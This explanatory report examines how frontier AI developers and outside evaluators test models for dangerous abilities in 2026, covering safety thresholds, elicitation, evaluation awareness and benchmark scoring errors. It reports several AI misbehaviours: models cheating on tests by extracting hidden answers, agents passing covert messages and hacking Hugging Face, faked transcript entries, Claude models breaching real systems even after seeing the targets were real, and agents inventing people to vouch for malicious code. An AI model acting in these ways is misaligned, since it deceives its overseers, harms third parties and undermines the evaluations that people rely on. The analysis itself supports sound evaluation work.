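Even a realistic test needs checking against outcomes. IIHS found the small-overlap problem by studying deaths in cars that had passed, which was possible because records of fatal crashes identify the car. Such records can also show that a pass mark is too low. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that most of the measurements still predicted drivers' deaths, even though at least three-quarters of the cars were already in the good range on most of them. Nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular Volkswagen, so regulators have to measure exhaust on the road. For Ontario's medical scribes, the nearest equivalent would be a count of errors in notes from real consultations.

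Carmakers adapt to a test, so the test also has to change. In 2003, only about one model in five earned a good rating in the original side test. By the time IIHS introduced a tougher version in 2021, nearly every model earned one, so the rating barely helped buyers choose between cars. All 20 models in IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* had good ratings under the old test, but their results varied widely under the new one. Eighteen years is a long time to leave a test unchanged, but annual revisions would be no better, because makers could not plan for them and buyers could not compare cars from different years. IIHS published its findings on passenger-side protection a year before it began issuing ratings, and some makers had improved their airbags by then.

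A regulator can also keep the requirement fixed while varying how it checks. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that, a week after the notice, the EPA told manufacturers it would add evaluations designed to find defeat devices to its own confirmatory tests. If the agency keeps the details secret, a manufacturer knows what limit its cars must meet but cannot write software to recognise every test.

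## The safety evaluations AI developers run before release

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly write their own safety limits and choose their own tests, whereas the US government sets the emissions limits for cars and specifies the laboratory tests. The leading AI developers publish their rules as safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will look for in a new model and what it will do if it finds them.

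### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a list of dangers, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon. For each one, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The developer then tests the model, judges whether it has crossed any threshold, and decides whether to release it and with what restrictions. It reports all this in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and can exceed 200 pages.

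Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, and their *System Card* (2026) explains the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that this model had reached only CB-1, and gave Fable, the public version, safeguards that block some requests about biology.

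Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it meets a California transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company tests its models under both frameworks, so the same evaluation can be used to look for dangers and to provide evidence to regulators.

### Claude Opus 5.5, from results to conclusions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model's results on a set of chemical and biological tests differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these limited its ability to replace scarce experts. Testers can measure a weakness, but deciding that it disqualifies a model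 takes judgment. The conclusion also depends on the earlier one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said it held "with some uncertainty".

A model can score much higher on an evaluation without changing the developer's conclusion. In one exercise, teams used a Claude model on research problems, and graders estimated how long the same work would have taken without it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each system card, quotes estimates of 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Of the 32 participants who used Mythos 5.2, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again put the model below the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what number would have reversed it. The DNA laboratories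 similarly set no acceptable error rate before testing.

The conclusion about hacking requires more inference from the test results. Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on every cyber test in its system card, and Anthropic saw "no indication" that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. That is reassuring only to the extent that the tests would have revealed such an ability.

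Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold on one test, which measures how well a model can run a covert influence campaign. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them, and because the campaign's targets were simulated. Both are good reasons to distrust the test, but simulated targets would be an equally good reason to distrust a low score, which a developer has less incentive to question.

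### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research includes a number, but people still disagree about it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

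In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, did some of that testing. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and set it five tasks. It wrote that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only Anthropic's could easily think METR had checked the threshold.

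The estimates then climbed towards the line. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz traces them from a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card to 1.7 in a later one. In early November, after an 11-week investigation inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

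When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later, its estimate was 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of its 100 fits of the trend, 32 gave a figure of 2 or more. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it believed internal use of the model did not double the pace of its research. Mowshowitz objected that nobody could say so with confidence on those numbers. The next day, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold after all, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

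An estimate of 1.88 with an interval that includes 2 leaves open whether the pace of progress doubled. A developer that must act unless it can rule out a doubling would have acted, while one that acts only when confident of a doubling would have waited. Developers can't use a test to choose between those rules. Anthropic did have an argument for waiting, because its estimate covered all progress and METR attributed only a majority of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounted for 70% of the extra 0.88, for example, it would multiply the pace by only about 1.6. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thought that on her reading of the policy the threshold had already been crossed.

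Crossing a warning threshold does not necessarily mean that a catastrophe is likely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Why failing a test proves little

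Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has a certain dangerous ability and that it lacks it. Her test would reveal the ability, if it exists, 40% of the time, and a model without the ability always fails. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that her test would reveal the ability 40% of the time if the model had it. If the model doesn't show the ability, her estimate falls only to 37.5%, which is hardly grounds for releasing the model without safeguards. If the test would have revealed the ability 90% of the time, her estimate would fall to about 9%.

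Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, which raises its test score. Evaluators may reword the instructions, supply software tools, allow more time and more attempts, or train the model further on similar problems. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds only once in 50 tries will usually fail ten times in a row, while someone who wants to misuse it can try 500 times. Safeguards can also hide ability, because a model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still be capable of answering it. Anthropic therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

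Outside evaluators often lack the time these tests need. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four days, though an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. Failing to find an ability in four days would be weaker evidence that the model lacks it than failing to find it in 20.

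An evaluator also has to consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had an AI system review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out before answering, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also asked OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made it more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading, though this second check depends on OpenAI's honesty.

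Evaluators can do more elicitation than the question calls for. If specialists spend weeks building tools around a model, the result shows what specialists can do with it, whereas CB-1 concerns people with basic training. But evaluators have more often done too little, and a developer under pressure to release a model has little reason to pay for another month of trying to draw out dangerous capabilities.

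### One set of runs, three time horizons

Success at a test ought to be stronger evidence than failure, provided that the model did what the test was meant to measure. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It uses such tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. The method fits a curve of the form

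P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is how long a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

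| How METR treated the runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

To see how the scoring rule can have such a large effect, suppose the model attempts six tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 2 out of 6 (33%) if cheating counts as failure, 2 out of 3 (67%) if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and 5 out of 6 (83%) if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore below 16 hours under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. Leaving runs out also cost METR all its data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

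When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can't tell from that run whether it could have solved the task honestly. New York's auditors have the same problem with applicants whose race is unknown. METR calculates its lowest figure by assuming the model would have failed every such task, and its highest by assuming it would have solved them all. Which figure is more useful depends on the danger. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with ordinary programming would want to count cheating as failure, but someone worried about hacking might count finding hidden source code as an ability in its own right.

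The range matters because each figure would support a different conclusion about the model's ability. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and behind Anthropic's Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it.

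### When a model recognises the test

AI models can come to recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise laboratory tests, but AI models can develop this ability without anyone intending it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios, looks for signs that the model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.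 The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

These figures do not show whether the model would otherwise have chosen something worse. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic advertised the best score of any model so far on this audit in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). A customer who knew both that score and the 36% figure could not tell how much of the good behaviour to expect in ordinary use.

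In a November study of six models, OpenAI counted how often they wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding tool. Such counts can miss suspicions that a model does not write down. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it.

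The damage to a test result depends on how often the model recognises tests and on how much that changes its behaviour. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes for tests and in 5% of the others. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 10% of real ones, then

rate in testing = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%
rate in use = 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%.

The evaluation would then understate the problem by more than half. If the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it was suspicious, its suspicions would not affect the result, however common they were.

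There is a little evidence that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an artificial environment that tempts a model to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a statement that the environment was part of a test of behaviour. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single case chosen to be revealing, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

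This makes a test that finds few faults harder to interpret than one that finds many. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI, was more positive. He told NPR he thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

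### How a scoring error becomes a finding

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can mislead even if the model never detects that it is being tested. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general ability and the computing power used to train them, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. Many of the most important tests in the 2026 system cards instead measure dangerous abilities, so a higher score is a worse result, and developers may be tempted to explain it away. Those tests also saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further gains. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research by August 2026.

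One way to check a benchmark is to alter its questions. A change in wording alone should leave a model's answers as they were, while a change in meaning should often alter them. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran such a check on five safety benchmarks and two small, freely available models, and recorded every mistake in their own software. They summarised each result as a ratio:

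effect of changing the meaning / effect of changing only the wording or format.

A ratio above 1 means the model responds more to meaning than to wording. The researchers kept the denominator at 0.01 or higher to avoid dividing by zero.

The researchers introduced a second bug while fixing the first. The scoring program looked for two possible answers among the 50 words the model was most likely to produce next. Usually neither was there, so the program used a default answer. Rewording a question then had no measured effect, while changing its meaning had an effect of 0.2 because the correct answer had changed. With 0.01 in place of zero in the denominator, the ratio would be 0.2/0.01, or 20, an excellent result caused entirely by the bug. The researchers noticed only when they inspected the raw probabilities. They now withhold any ratio with a denominator below 0.02, which would have excluded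 this one.

Another error reversed the meaning of a score. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark presents two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the software that loaded the questions had marked the more stereotyped sentence as correct. One model's score of 0.99 therefore meant that it had almost always preferred the stereotype, although the score looked like near-perfect fairness. In a third case, the program could read only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong.

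Some results remain ambiguous even when the software works. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, tests whether a model's answers change when a question mentions a different group of people. One model's answers did not change at all, as expected of a fair model. But it had answered only 34% of the original questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing among three options, so it may have been fair or may not have understood the questions.

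Li and colleagues used 200 questions from each benchmark and do not claim to know how common such errors are elsewhere. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have earned their highest grade, because they had not finished building two of the six checks it requires. They did not examine any frontier developer's system card, but their findings are relevant to those cards because no one could have detected any of these errors from the final numbers alone. They recommend that auditors publish a history of the bugs they found, including each wrong number and how much it changed after the fix.

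### Developers who write their own thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the main change as less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall risk assessments, with regular Risk Reports covering all the company's models. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

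Anthropic has since changed individual thresholds as well. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists new versions of the thresholds for AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. The version of the policy that Cotra describes took effect in July, so the threshold that Opus 5.5 stayed below in September was less than three months old. A company that can change a threshold shortly before its models reach it will attract suspicion even if it has good reasons.

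Anthropic may well have had good reasons for the changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the definitions had gone from simple statements to more specific ones, which should make them harder to bend. Tests saturate and new dangers appear, so a framework that was never revised would become outdated, like the side-impact crash test that stayed the same for 18 years. Anthropic has also revised its ratings for the worse. ai.rud.is reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding that one of its safeguards had a gap for 11 months.

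OpenAI is the strongest example of a developer applying its own rules at some cost to itself. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, a finding no regulator had made. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI gave up some sales by restricting the product.

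OpenAI may have had motives besides caution, since customers could also take a Critical rating as a sign that the model is extremely capable. OpenAI also made the declaration after its agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and by then a claim that its next model was harmless would have been hard to defend. The declaration is therefore better evidence that a developer will apply its framework when the public can already see the danger than when only the developer's own tests could reveal it.

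## AI agent incidents of 2026 and the open-ended tests that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out many steps on its own. These agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack.

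### What the safety documents had said

Published safety documents had already shown that agents cheat. In June, METR had reported frequent cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier METR report found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's developers had also estimated that the intended attack was impossible for 30% to 40% of its target programs. An honest agent would therefore often have had no way to succeed.

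It was harder to tell from documents whether OpenAI would notice serious misbehaviour. METR had been somewhat reassured about OpenAI's monitoring because Sol cheated so openly. A month later, OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model rather than Sol, but OpenAI was responsible for monitoring both.

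### From notes between agents to a break-in

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to May. Some agents in training had tasks that depended on files they could not access, and began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. By 26 May, agents had used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around that time.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service, and responders found that it had been under unauthorised administrator control. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents had understood what the notes meant.

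By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They used software flaws and login credentials exposed online to enter the company's production systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. OpenAI was investigating an alarm about its own network on 20 July when it discovered that its agents had taken part in the break-in.

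On paper, OpenAI had much of what a compliance check would look for. It had isolated test environments, a monitoring tool that raised alarms, responders on call and an incident response plan, and it had reported a flaw in the package service to the developer. An assessor could have ticked off every item without learning that responders let the June run continue, or that supposedly separate agents could communicate through a shared service. OpenAI disclosed the warnings itself, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the report as an account of warnings that the company had missed or failed to act on.

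### What the outside investigators learned

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, had described them as looking for answers to the benchmark, and OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string that ExploitGym accepts as proof of a successful attack. They held back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a string obtained the wrong way.

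OpenAI had never set up that check. An agent could have submitted the string and received full marks without attacking its target, so the score had little construct validity as a measure of hacking skill. Someone who saw only the results could not have known whether the agent had carried out the attack or faked it.

The transcripts also showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part. At least one agent declined and called the activity malicious, according to an excerpt that a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

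A bigger problem for auditors is that some of the records were false. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), an agent made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless those logs differed from the transcripts METR received. The false entries METR found were small tests of the technique, aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

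OpenAI supplied the best evidence about the role of impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

### How far the investigation reached

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196, chosen by whether the agent had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without the extra transcripts, their conclusions would have depended heavily on OpenAI's judgment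 of what was relevant.

OpenAI set the dates covered by METR's review and agreed its seven questions. The review did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned fixes or the effectiveness of its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed to the narrow period, 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the warnings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning. METR wrote that, except where the report says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. It also admitted that its editorial decisions had been affected by a fear of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders, though it stood by the findings.

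The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should cover, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

The investigators could complete their work in six days only because AI did most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the attacking agents. Sol made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and in one case it did not state explicitly that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied to the investigators, but was not confident that METR would have noticed if it had.

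### Three breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

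The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. An assessor could have discovered the mistake by trying to load an outside web page from a test machine, but not by reading the instructions.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it decided that its target was real. Anthropic found it mildly encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but warned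 that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how each one began, but it fits the four Opus runs less well, because the model continued after it had recognized the mistake.

The incidents also suggest that a test can make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Mythos 5 did something harmful because it thought it was being tested, which complicates the worry that models behave better when they recognise a test.

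### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was comparing two simulated computer networks when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. By then, AISI had run seven models a total of 122 times. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

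Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had 44 clean runs between them, which by the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to about 7%. But that rule assumes independent runs, and here one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to a single line of activity. The 21% could therefore be a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions in a new set of runs.

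AISI had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI points out that the agents were told which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled classifiers.

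These conditions better explain how the agents could do harm than why they deceived people without being asked to. Some did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that the people were real. Its figures show what these models can do with their filters off, but don't give a rate for the versions customers use.

### Two pictures of GPT-6 Astra

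AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people will install. The tests were fully simulated, so no real software was at risk, and the cyber classifiers were again off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

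OpenAI had reported that Astra was less likely than Sol overall to violate security and safety restrictions. In one simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 of the more serious flags for misbehaviour and Sol 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results could be right. The rate that AISI measured depends on ability as well as inclination:

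P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Suppose that both models attempt an attack in 30% of runs. If Sol succeeds in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, they complete attacks in 6.3% and 29.1% of runs, almost exactly the reported figures, even though both are equally inclined to attack. Astra did become better at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found substantial improvement on easy, medium and hard challenges, though Astra solved none of the hardest. Completed attacks are what matter to a possible victim, but a developer deciding how to retrain the model needs to know separately how often it attempts an attack and how often those attempts succeed.

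### The release that OpenAI called off

In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is stronger evidence that a developer acted on its own tests than the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra was, because the public had not seen GPT-6.1 do anything wrong.

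OpenAI was nevertheless under heavy scrutiny. Days earlier, it had paused training and other work on its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The same test results might not have stopped a release when the company was under less scrutiny. The word "reliably" also doesn't specify a numerical threshold that a later model would have to reach.

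### Rates without a common denominator

Failure-seeking tests produce striking counts, but the people who run them have not agreed what to divide by. The incidents of 2026 yield very different rates:

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 700 agents that joined the attack | About 1,200 agents on the message board | 58% |
| METR | The same 700 agents | All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% |
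| AISI | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 runs | 8.2% |
| Anthropic | 6 runs that breached real systems | 141,006 runs reviewed | 0.004% |

METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so 20,000 is an assumption, and a larger number would lower the share. At Anthropic's rate, a batch of 122 runs would have about a 0.5% chance of containing at least one breach. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models are safer than those AISI tested, because Mythos 5 appears in both rows and the tasks, instructions and internet access all differed.

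The tester's budget also affects what a test finds. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them reason, so a tester with less money could have run the same benchmark honestly and seen little of this behaviour.

### When the test does the damage

Evaluators remove a model's usual safeguards to measure the worst it can do, so preventing harm depends on containment. After the incident, OpenAI estimated that using the software and instructions from its ordinary products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. METR did not check this estimate. If it is correct, the test conditions created much of the danger. The companies whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part in any test.

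Stricter isolation would give more protection but make the tests less realistic and perhaps easier for a model to recognise. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

An ordinary checklist could have covered several of the precautions that failed. Someone could have confirmed that test machines were cut off from the internet, that each task had a solution, and that an alarm would stop a run. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the activity was real but let the run continue.

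## Who checks frontier AI developers in 2026, and against what

OpenAI wrote its new rule on serious alerts itself. An outsider could ask whether its staff follow the rule, whether 30 minutes is too long to leave an agent running, or how much damage the agents could do in that time. OpenAI could do well on one of these questions and badly on another. American state laws mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it, while European law also lets a regulator dispute whether the precautions are adequate and test the model.

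### What each rule makes someone check

| Rule | What a checker looks at | Who checks | Dates | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Whether the developer published a framework, followed it and described it honestly | Attorney General | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | A new state office and the Attorney General | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
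| Illinois SB 315 | The same again, plus the developer's internal controls | An independent auditor hired by the developer, and the Attorney General | In force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | Whether the developer has adequately assessed and reduced the risks, and if necessary the model itself | European Commission | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
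| White House Accord | Whether the developer's safety controls work | An outside auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The framework must describe the company's approach to capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, but the company sets the thresholds and decides how much outside evaluation to commission. The requirement to "describe" an approach is about as demanding as the requirements to "address" and "consider" in the standard for DNA software.

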